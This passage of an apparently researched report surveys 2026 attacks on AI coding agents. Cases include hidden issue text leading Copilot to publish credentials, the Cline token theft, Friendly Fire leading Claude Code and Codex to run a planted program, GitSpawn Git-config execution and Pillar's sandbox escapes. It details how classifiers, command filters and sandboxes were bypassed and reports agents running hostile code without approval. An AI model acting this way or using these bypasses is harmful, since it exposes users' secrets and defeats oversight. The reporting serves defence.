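| GitHub's Copilot agent | Guan | Hidden text in an issue led the agent to publish four credentials | GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500 |
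| Google's Gemini CLI | Meged | A process without secrets in its own environment could read those of the process that started it | Google gave it the maximum severity of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust |
| OpenAI's Codex | Meged | The agent could write an instruction file in one pass, and a second pass with more privileges trusted it | OpenAI split the two passes into isolated jobs |

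The Copilot agent, which writes code and opens pull requests, had the most protection of the four. The attack on it also required somebody at the project to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because the rest of the text was in an HTML comment.

GitHub had put three limits around the agent that did not depend on the model's judgement. It removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, scanned the agent's changes for credentials before publishing them, and allowed network connections only to listed sites. Guan got past all three. The shell could still inspect other processes on the machine, some of which still held secrets. The scanner checked only for credentials in their usual form, so it missed the ones the agent had encoded. The network list had to include GitHub because the agent sends code there, so Guan was able to get the stolen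 credentials out in an ordinary pull request.

GitHub called the exposure "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. OpenAI and Google did more in response to Meged's findings than add an entry to a denylist. OpenAI split the two Codex passes into separate jobs, which removed the shared folder through which the less trusted pass could influence the other.

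These are demonstrations of limited scope. Guan notes that GitHub does not give secrets to pull requests from forks by default, so an outsider's attack on Anthropic's security reviewer works only if the project has chosen to provide them. Workflows for issues lack this protection because they run in the project's own context. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of Meged's findings.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

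Microsoft started its research because it had seen people attempt prompt injection against several vendors' AI workflows in public repositories. In one case, an attacker opened an issue with instructions inside an HTML comment. In another, the attacker disguised the instructions as a request for a diagnostic feature. The target was an AI workflow that could search a documentation project, read its files and propose changes. The agent found the page the attacker had named and added an invisible image tag containing hostile code.

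If a maintainer had merged the change, the documentation site would have run that code in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. But the repository was a fork of the real documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked. The injection succeeded against a live agent, though Microsoft does not report any victims.

An incident at Cline, the maker of one of the coding agents in Rombaut's comparison, did reach users. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code Action responded to new issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the model had access to a shell. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could use an issue's title to get Claude to install the attacker's package, whose installation script would then run on the machine. Cline later wrote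 that such a setup is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The workflow's GitHub token could not change Cline's code, and each job ran on a new virtual machine, which is a strong boundary. But the jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps copies of dependencies so that later jobs don't have to download them again. An attacker who controlled the issue workflow could replace those copies. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for normal releases.

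Adnan Khan tested the prompt injection on a copy of the repository and reported the problem on January 1, 2026. He sent several more messages but got no useful reply, and published the details on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous sender claimed to Khan to have working credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

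On February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. With the same access, the intruder could have published malware. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that version 2.3.0 was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period (Briefly, *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, 2026). Cline's extensions for code editors, which have millions of users, were unaffected.

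The attacker probably got in through prompt injection. Cline names the issue workflow as the cause, and Khan saw nightly jobs fail between January 31 and February 3 in a way that suggested cache tampering. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, concludes that another person found Khan's test and used the method before Khan published it. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

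Cline has since dropped its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and when its staff replace a credential, they now test that the old one has stopped working. GitHub now gives `pull_request_target` jobs only read access to the default branch's cache unless a maintainer overrides this. Microsoft advises other projects that no AI workflow should combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally, a principle known as the Agents Rule of Two.

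## Friendly Fire, 2026: a security reviewer that ran the code it was checking

Companies sometimes ask a coding agent to look for security problems in a library that someone else wrote. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, published an attack on this practice, which they called Friendly Fire. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test a library they had tampered with, and both agents ran the hostile program hidden in it.

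Most of the attacks on GitHub workflows used tools that a sandbox or permission rule failed to cover. Friendly Fire worked without such a gap, by making a hostile command look like part of the task. Both agents were in modes where a classifier, a second model that judges proposed actions, approves commands in place of the user.

### The experiment

Khlaaf and Milanov added a hostile program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. They also added project documentation that made running the program seem a normal part of checking the library. Nothing in geopy's own code used the program. They then gave each agent a one-line request to perform security testing on the folder. Both agents were stock installations on Linux, without plug-ins or custom configuration files.

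| Agent | Versions | Models | Approval mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex CLI | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The agents read the documentation, inspected the program, judged it a legitimate security tool and ran it without asking the user. Khlaaf and Milanov had written the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both models still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injection, neither found any.

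In an earlier, blunter attempt, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for AI agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not.

An attacker might be a library's own maintainer, as with jqwik, or someone who has broken into a popular project and published a tampered version. Some companies install new versions of their dependencies automatically. Khlaaf and Milanov point out that if these companies also have an agent check each update for tampering, the check itself would set off the attack.

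The researchers write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. They stopped once the program had run, and did not try to gain further privileges or escape a sandbox. The Hacker News reported no known use of the attack by criminals.

The program may have had less access under Codex than the press coverage suggests. The Hacker News reported that it ran directly on the host with no sandbox. That fits Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. But Codex by default confines commands to an OS-level sandbox with no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Khlaaf and Milanov do not specify whether Codex ran the program inside that sandbox or got approval to run it outside. If it ran inside, the attacker's code could have changed little beyond the project folder and could not have sent anything out.

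### Approval by a person

With ordinary approval prompts, the user in Friendly Fire would have seen a request to run what looked like the project's own security check. To refuse it for the right reason, they would have had to examine the program themselves, the work they had just given the agent.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figures alone don't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

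Anthropic also tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

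Anthropic published these results to support a change it was making to its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own machines might do better. The drop during a session is consistent with fatigue, but it could partly reflect that testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program, so they permitted almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*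 that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox.

### Approval by a rule

A command filter doesn't become less reliable with repeated use, and persuasive text in a document has no effect on it. But the filter has to determine what a shell will do with a line of text, and there are many ways to put one shell command inside another.

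At the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of the security company Palo Alto Networks presented the flaws they had reported in coding agents. *Bad Vibes* lists 26 flaws in the command filters of 16 products, 43 in limits on file access, and 13 escapes from the agents' own sandboxes. The table covers the larger products in which they found command-filter flaws. A dash means they list no flaw of that kind.

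| Product | Command-filter flaws | File-access flaws | Sandbox escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 4 | 5 | – |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Roo Code | 2 | 1 | – |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Copilot in VS Code | 1 | 2 | – |

Amp, Cline, Codebuff, Crush, GitHub Copilot CLI, Kilo Code, OpenCode, Qodo and Zencoder had one command-filter flaw each. These counts depend on where the researchers looked, so they don't show which products are safer. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that an agent with few published vulnerabilities probably has more that nobody has catalogued.

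Gemini CLI's filter was supposed to split each line of PowerShell, a Windows shell, into separate commands and check each one against an allowlist. Because of a bug, Gemini CLI used a different shell and checked only the start of each line, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a permitted one. Google fixed the bug, but the researchers got past the filter again. PowerShell is a full programming language, and it can start a program in ways that its own parser does not class as a command.

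Even a filter without such bugs could not have checked what the program in Friendly Fire did. A strict filter would have left the decision to the user, and a filter with a broad rule would have let the command run. The next section describes a related flaw in Codex, which trusted a command because of its name.

### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode allows some actions without review, including reading files and editing files in the project folder. It sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to the classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic removed these so that hostile files and the agent's arguments couldn't influence the decision. A separate check scans incoming text for prompt injection and adds a warning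 for the main model.

The classifier works well against a command that sends passwords to an unknown website, because such a command is suspicious in any context. In Friendly Fire, the user had asked for security testing, and the agent proposed a command that appeared to run a security test. The evidence against the command was in the program itself, which the classifier does not receive. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier should block code cloned from external repositories but trust the repository the user is working in. Because geopy was already on the machine when the session began, the classifier may have had no sign that it came from outside.

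OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different design, in which Codex works inside a sandbox and the classifier judges only requests to go beyond it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this one receives the output of the agent's tools, so it has more evidence but is also more exposed to hostile text. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 needed review and that the classifier denied seven of them.

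Error rates vary greatly with the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's aim was clear, but the permitted scope or risk was not. The other results below come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic.

| Classifier | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
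| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests | 81% |
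| Codex auto-review | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| Codex auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections leading to code execution or data theft | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The same mistake probably helped Friendly Fire, since a user who asks for security testing seems to have agreed to a security tool. In ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions.

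Ji and colleagues designed their test to be hard, and they do not regard their 81% as contradicting Anthropic's numbers. Part of the 81% is explained by edits to files in the project, which the classifier never reviews and which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the usual command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions that the classifier did review, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones.

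All these figures are averages over a fixed set of cases, and a new attack may succeed much more often. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic had hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

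On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that started with a request to summarise a web page. The attack succeeded in ten of 15 runs, according to the counts for its three variants in Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Trajectory Labs' scenarios did not include this attack, so both results can be correct.

Claude refused, as Rehberger had expected, to run a program that came with the page. It wrote its own instead, which loaded a hostile file from the same download. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, credits a reader with pointing out that Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker, so this was not a classic prompt injection. A scanner that looks for hostile instructions could miss it. In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile process and tried to stop it, but auto mode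 blocked the clean-up command.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about Friendly Fire, although it fell outside the companies' vulnerability disclosure policies. ITPro asked both companies for comment for *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* but had received no reply by publication. Anthropic did respond to Rehberger, telling him that auto mode was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger paraphrased the company as calling the mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

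Auto mode is therefore not a security boundary by the test that Microsoft applies to Windows, because Anthropic does not treat a way around it as a vulnerability. Consistent with that reply, Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Cat Wu of Anthropic sounded more confident earlier in the summer, telling Willison and a conference audience that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Trębacz and colleagues write that nobody should treat auto-review as a guarantee of security, and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

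When Khlaaf and Milanov published, users had to turn these modes on themselves. Five weeks later, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and has since done the same for interactive sessions on every plan. This is probably an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything or turn the prompts off. It also means that more people will review untrusted code in the mode Friendly Fire exploited, without having chosen it.

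### Whether better models would solve the problem

Khlaaf and Milanov believe nobody can fix these flaws in the model itself. Research on other attacks partly supports this view. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) hid harmful requests in software issues and gave them to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. The agents carried out 66.5% of the requests. Almost all the refusals came from the models rather than the agents' own safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective than the GPT models and tended to block the actions with the greatest impact.

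The benchmark's 4,176 runs covered a narrow range of cases. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* notes that all 696 issues were variations on six originals from two repositories, and that every run used the same task prompt. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the danger to an ordinary project.

Newer models do better against known attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested current models on hidden instructions that people had placed on GitHub. One small, fast model obeyed some of them, and in one case contacted the attacker's server and printed environment variables. The stronger models resisted, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often did so by returning no answer, in 16 and 22 of 43 runs respectively. This protects the reviewer from the injection, but an attacker could use the same text to prevent a review. Removing HTML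 comments stopped every attack in the test. Removing them would not have affected Friendly Fire, which used visible documentation.

The user's request also affects the risk. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports that, in experiments with poisoned repositories, agents warned the user less often when asked to run the tests than when asked to prepare the environment. Vaguer requests led Codex to explore the project more thoroughly, and fewer attacks succeeded. Friendly Fire's request for "security testing" may have helped the attacker by making it natural for the agent to run something.

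An AI reviewer of untrusted code needs protection that still works after the model makes a mistake. Models can improve a great deal, and each improvement makes attacks harder, but Friendly Fire worked on models that had noticed something wrong, and Rehberger's attack exploited a correct refusal.

### Refuse the job or isolate it

Khlaaf and Milanov advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to give untrusted data to any agent that can execute arbitrary code or reach a security-critical environment, including the host, or whose output informs security decisions. The last condition would rule out any AI security review of outside code, even by a model that only reads the code, because such a review is meant to inform a security decision.

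"Friendly Fire" argues that requiring a person to approve every action is also inadequate, because people get fatigued and lose the automation they wanted. It does not rely on sandboxes either, because hostile code inside one can look for a way out, and it cites two vulnerabilities in Claude Code's own sandbox. The experiment did not test sandbox escapes.

The 13 escapes that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported are better evidence. The sandboxes they examined enclosed only the tool that runs commands, while file tools and pre-approved commands worked outside. They found that most flaws in those outer parts were also sandbox escapes. The same gap let attackers in at CodeRabbit and in Claude Code's GitHub Action. This gap is a strong reason to distrust a sandbox around one tool, but a weaker reason to distrust a container or virtual machine around the whole agent, which Ashkenazi and Tsukerman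 recommend. Containers also have flaws that allow escapes, but an attacker who has only fooled the model would still need to find one.

Others accept that the models are vulnerable but draw a different conclusion from AI Now's. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, blames combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive environments in one process, with only a classifier as a guard. Rehberger recommends a container, virtual machine or OS-level sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials inside, and Willison agrees. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* already recommended using it in isolated environments.

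If Khlaaf and Milanov had run their test in a disposable virtual machine containing only the doctored library, with a credential proxy as its one outside connection, the hostile program would still have run but found nothing worth stealing, as with RuboCop in a sealed container. It could still have wasted some of the owner's money on model calls or tried to break out of the virtual machine.

The hostile program could also have falsified the review. If the company then installed the library because the report was clean, the program would reach the machines that the isolation had protected. AI Now's concern about output that informs security decisions is strongest here, and isolation does not address it. A team can have one agent read the code and report before anything runs, then have another test the code in a separate environment. The attacker's program then cannot alter the first report,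 though the library's documentation might still mislead the model that writes it. A clean report from either agent is weak evidence that a library is safe.

Isolation also fails if the agent can get permission to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approves about 99% of Codex's requests to do so, so protection in those cases depends on the classifier's accuracy. OpenAI lets users turn off approval requests while keeping the sandbox on. That setting is safer for an unattended review of a stranger's code, though some builds will fail.

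## GitSpawn and the Pillar findings, 2026: repository files that trusted programs run

A project folder contains settings for the programs that work on it, including Git, code editors and coding agents. Some of these settings can name a command to run. In 2026, two security companies showed that an attacker could use such settings to run code outside an agent's sandbox while the sandbox kept working. Manifold Security found that starting some agents triggered commands in hostile Git settings before the agents had run anything in the sandbox. Pillar Security found that a sandboxed agent could write a file inside the project, which the sandbox allowed, and that an editor or another program outside the sandbox would then run it.

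### GitSpawn: code that runs before the agent starts work

When a coding agent opens a project, it usually runs Git in the background to check the current branch and which files have changed. Git's `core.fsmonitor` setting speeds this up by specifying a command that runs a helper program to report changes. Git reads that command from the configuration file in the repository's hidden `.git` folder. If an attacker wrote that file, the agent's routine status check runs the attacker's program.

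On September 1, 2026, Manifold published eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents and named them GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the attacker's command runs with the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user accepted the folder trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user logged in, and in Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke.

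Two of the eight flaws were in code review features. The review command in goose, an open-source agent, ran the attacker's program before contacting a model. The other flaw was in Claude Code's ultrareview, a paid review that runs in the cloud. A user who started either review to check whether a folder was safe could have triggered the attack.

### Why a clone is safe and a zip file is not

Cloning a repository downloads the project's files and history, and Git creates a new `.git` folder with its own configuration on the receiving machine. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) explains that Git's protocol does not transmit the original repository's local settings. Fetching or pulling later changes doesn't transfer them either. But a repository copied through a zip file, shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick keeps its original `.git` folder, including the attacker's settings. All of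 Manifold's demonstrations used zip files.

A reviewer that makes a fresh clone for each pull request is not exposed to GitSpawn when it starts. Git does not track the contents of the `.git` folder, so the pull request can't add the hostile setting. The danger returns if a client supplies its code as an archive, or if an installation script or test writes to `.git` and a later step of the same job runs Git outside the sandbox.

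Cloning protects only against settings in the `.git` folder. The security company Mindgard found that when Cursor, an AI code editor, loaded a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. An attacker could commit a hostile program under Git's name, and an ordinary clone would include it. Mindgard told Cursor about the flaw in December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was still no patch seven months later.

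### The vendors' patches

The danger of this Git setting was publicly known well before coding agents became common. The editor VS Code stopped running Git in untrusted folders in 2021, and the researcher Justin Steven described the attack in detail in 2022. Git's developers regard such settings as features and have no plans to change them, so each program that calls Git has to protect itself.

The responses in the table come mainly from *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026). The status is as of September 1, 2026, when Manifold retested the agents it lists as open.

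| Agent | Vendor's response | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | OpenAI published three vulnerability records | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program, and in the desktop apps |
| goose | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed, apparently without an advisory |
| Claude Code, at startup | Closed as a duplicate | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, ultrareview | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
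| Qwen Code | Alibaba accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | xAI closed it as a duplicate of a report it had classed as merely informative | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | No assessment after six contacts through five channels | Open in 0.21.0 |

The ultrareview flaw was still unresolved about nine days later, according to Digital Matters. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that slightly newer versions of Claude Code, 2.1.263 to 2.1.266, contain options that switch off `core.fsmonitor` and Git hooks. But the ultrareview flaw depends on a different Git setting, which Manifold has kept secret, so the presence of those options does not show that Anthropic has fixed it. Until Anthropic confirms a fix, it is safer not to start ultrareview on a folder that arrived as files.

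Anthropic had already fixed the startup problem in November 2025, when it stopped Claude Code from checking Git's status before the user trusted the folder, but the old behaviour was back by June 2026. paddo attributes the repeated failures to Anthropic's choice to remove dangerous settings from individual Git commands, rather than run no Git commands until the user trusts the project, as VS Code does. Every new feature that calls Git therefore needs the same treatment, and ultrareview, which Anthropic added after the earlier fix, did not remove every dangerous setting. OpenAI's three vulnerability records likewise each concern a different Git setting, and Git has others.

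Users can't easily protect themselves through Git. Since 2022, Git has had an optional protection against repositories hidden inside other repositories, which commentators often recommend. grith, which sells a security product for agents, tested this protection against an ordinary repository with a hostile setting, and the attack still worked. Turning off the setting in a user's global configuration doesn't help, because the repository's own configuration takes priority. Overriding the setting in the Git command itself worked in grith's test, but the agent's developer has to do that.

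A sandbox around the whole agent would contain GitSpawn without needing a list of settings, because the attacker's program would inherit the agent's limits. grith demonstrated this with its own product, which supervises the agent and everything the agent starts. The product intercepted a hostile program's attempt to read a decoy key. Claude Code's built-in sandbox did not contain GitSpawn because the agent runs its startup checks outside that sandbox.

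### What runs after a user trusts a project

Not running Git until the user trusts a folder protects users who refuse to trust it. *Before the first prompt* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, examines what happens to users who accept. In both Codex and Claude Code, the researchers' code ran before the user had typed a request.

OpenAI had already restricted hooks in Codex, so those in a project's settings do not run until the user has reviewed them. Codex stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition and asks again if the definition changes. The hash does not cover the script that the hook starts, so an attacker could still change the script. Datadog used MCP instead. A project's Codex settings can list programs to run as local MCP servers, and Codex started them as soon as the trusted project opened, whether or not the model ever used them.

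In Claude Code, a project's settings can change environment variables, including PATH, which determines where the system looks for programs. The researchers pointed PATH at a folder in the repository, and Claude Code's background checks then ran a program from that folder instead of Git. Several other variables can have similar effects, and any program may define its own variable that does too, so Datadog thinks a denylist of variable names will always be incomplete.

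These settings are ordinary project files, so cloning a repository copies them, and a pull request can add or change them. This makes them a more direct threat to a code reviewer than GitSpawn. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) had already reported that hooks, MCP servers and environment variables in Claude Code projects could let an attacker run commands and steal Anthropic API keys from people who cloned and opened a repository.

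Criminals use the same approach. In a campaign Microsoft described, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust a project, and VS Code then ran a hostile task from it. Three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time the developer reopened the project. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. It also offers a search for risky settings, but warns that an empty result does not prove a project is safe.

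### Trust that outlasts the files

In February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI attach trust to a project's folder and keep it when the contents change. A user's review before trusting the project therefore doesn't cover later changes. If somebody alters an MCP server's command and the user pulls the change, the agent runs the new command without asking. Mindgard found nine other routes in Claude Code with the same gap, though not all of them led to running commands.

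All three companies declined to treat this as a vulnerability, for reasons set out in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Anthropic held that trusting a project means trusting its current and future contents, and that users should rely on ordinary practices such as code review. OpenAI worried that asking users again after each change would cause approval fatigue. Google said the behaviour was intended.

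Anthropic's answer relies on somebody reviewing a change before the agent opens it, but an AI reviewer has to open the change to review it. If a maintainer trusts their own project and then checks out a stranger's pull request in the same folder, that trust also covers the stranger's settings, even though the maintainer granted it for different files.

Mindgard proposes storing hashes of every settings file that can start a program and of the scripts it refers to, and asking for approval again when any of them changes. Codex already does part of this for hooks. Cursor made a similar change in 2025, after Check Point Research found that it approved MCP servers by name and ignored changes to their commands. VS Code also asks again when an MCP server's configuration changes.

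Anthropic's study of testers supports OpenAI's worry about fatigue, but Mindgard points out that these files seldom change once a project is set up, so the extra prompts would be rare. The proposal is therefore reasonable for a person working on a familiar project. When a reviewer runs unattended, nobody is there to answer prompts, but it can ignore the agent settings in the repository and take its settings from a folder that the pull request cannot change, as BoostSecurity recommends for linters.

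### Pillar's seven findings: code that runs after the agent writes

GitSpawn requires an attacker to deliver the hostile setting, but a prompt injection can also make an agent create one itself. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published on July 20, described seven ways Pillar's researchers had escaped the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, an AI code editor from Google. The injected text could be in a README, an issue, a dependency or a diff.

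| Product | What the agent wrote or reached | What ran the attacker's code | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox had not blocked | macOS, outside the sandbox | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's control socket | Docker Desktop | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid a bounty but classed it as informational; Gemini CLI's team said its documentation covered the risk |
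| Cursor | A Python interpreter inside the project | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Git settings, through a command that Codex considered safe | Git, the next time someone asked for a diff | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook system | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
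| Antigravity | A task file for the editor | The editor's task runner | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

In most of these cases, the sandbox let the agent write anywhere in the project, on the assumption that files there could not affect the rest of the machine. But the editor around the agent constantly reads those files and acts on them without the agent's restrictions. Supervising only the agent and its child processes was enough for GitSpawn, but it would miss code that the editor or Docker starts.

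### Four failure modes

Cohen and colleagues group the seven findings into four failure modes: denylists that fall behind the operating system, project settings that are really code, commands that a product trusts by name, and privileged services outside the sandbox.

Pillar's example of a denylist is Antigravity's macOS sandbox. *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) examines its Seatbelt profile, which permitted every operation except those it listed. The list did not cover all of the many ways one program can get another started on macOS. Pillar recommends an allowlist instead.

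Four findings involved project settings that are really code. One concerned Python virtual environments, which are folders that each contain a Python interpreter and the packages for one project. When Cursor opens a project, its Python extension runs any interpreters in these folders to find out their versions. A sandboxed agent could replace an interpreter with a hostile program, and the extension would run it outside the sandbox.

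Forbidding the agent to write to folders with the usual names would not have stopped the attack. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains that the extension recognises a virtual environment by its contents, so the attack also worked from folders named `data_cache` and `build_output`. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The flaw has a severity of 7.7 out of 10.

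A similar mistake weakened Cursor's protection of Git settings. The sandbox stopped the agent from writing to `.git/config`, but Git can keep a repository's data in a folder with another name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create such a repository. Cursor's Git extension detected it and checked its status, which ran a program through the `core.fsmonitor` setting, as in GitSpawn. Cohen suggests that editors switch the setting off while looking for repositories and ask the user before trusting one that an agent created.

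Cursor also supported hooks in Claude Code's format, so that teams could use one set of hooks with both products. The agent could write a hook into the project, and Cursor would run it outside the sandbox when the agent finished its turn. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) recommends running hooks under the same limits as the agent's shell commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirms that Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run these commands without dedicated approval.

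Antigravity's stricter Secure Mode blocked writes to the `.git` folder and to some sensitive files in the editor's settings folder. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) still got the agent to write a task file in the settings folder, and the editor later ran the task automatically.

The Codex finding shows that an allowlist can fail too, if its entries are too broad. Codex considered certain commands safe with any options and ran them without approval, outside the sandbox. One was a Git command that normally displays a commit but has an option to write its output to a file. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, used that option to replace the repository's Git settings, so that the next request for a diff started a hostile program. Codex would have asked before running an ordinary download command, but it ran the Git command without asking.

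Bugcrowd's staff, who received the report for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI agreed that the flaw was serious, with a severity of 8.6, and released a fix four weeks after the report. Checking the command's options as well as its name would have blocked this attack, but someone would have to assess each of Git's many options. Removing Git from the list is simpler but leads to more prompts.

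### The Docker socket

Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers on a Mac, includes a privileged background service, or daemon. Other programs send the daemon instructions through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. The daemon can create a container with access to the user's files, so anyone who can use the socket can access those files.

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all had macOS sandboxes that denied everything by default, as Pillar recommends. A sandboxed agent could still reach Docker's socket when network access was turned on. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) used the socket to read and write the user's entire home directory, including login keys and browser data. The agent's own process stayed within its limits because Docker read and wrote the files for it.

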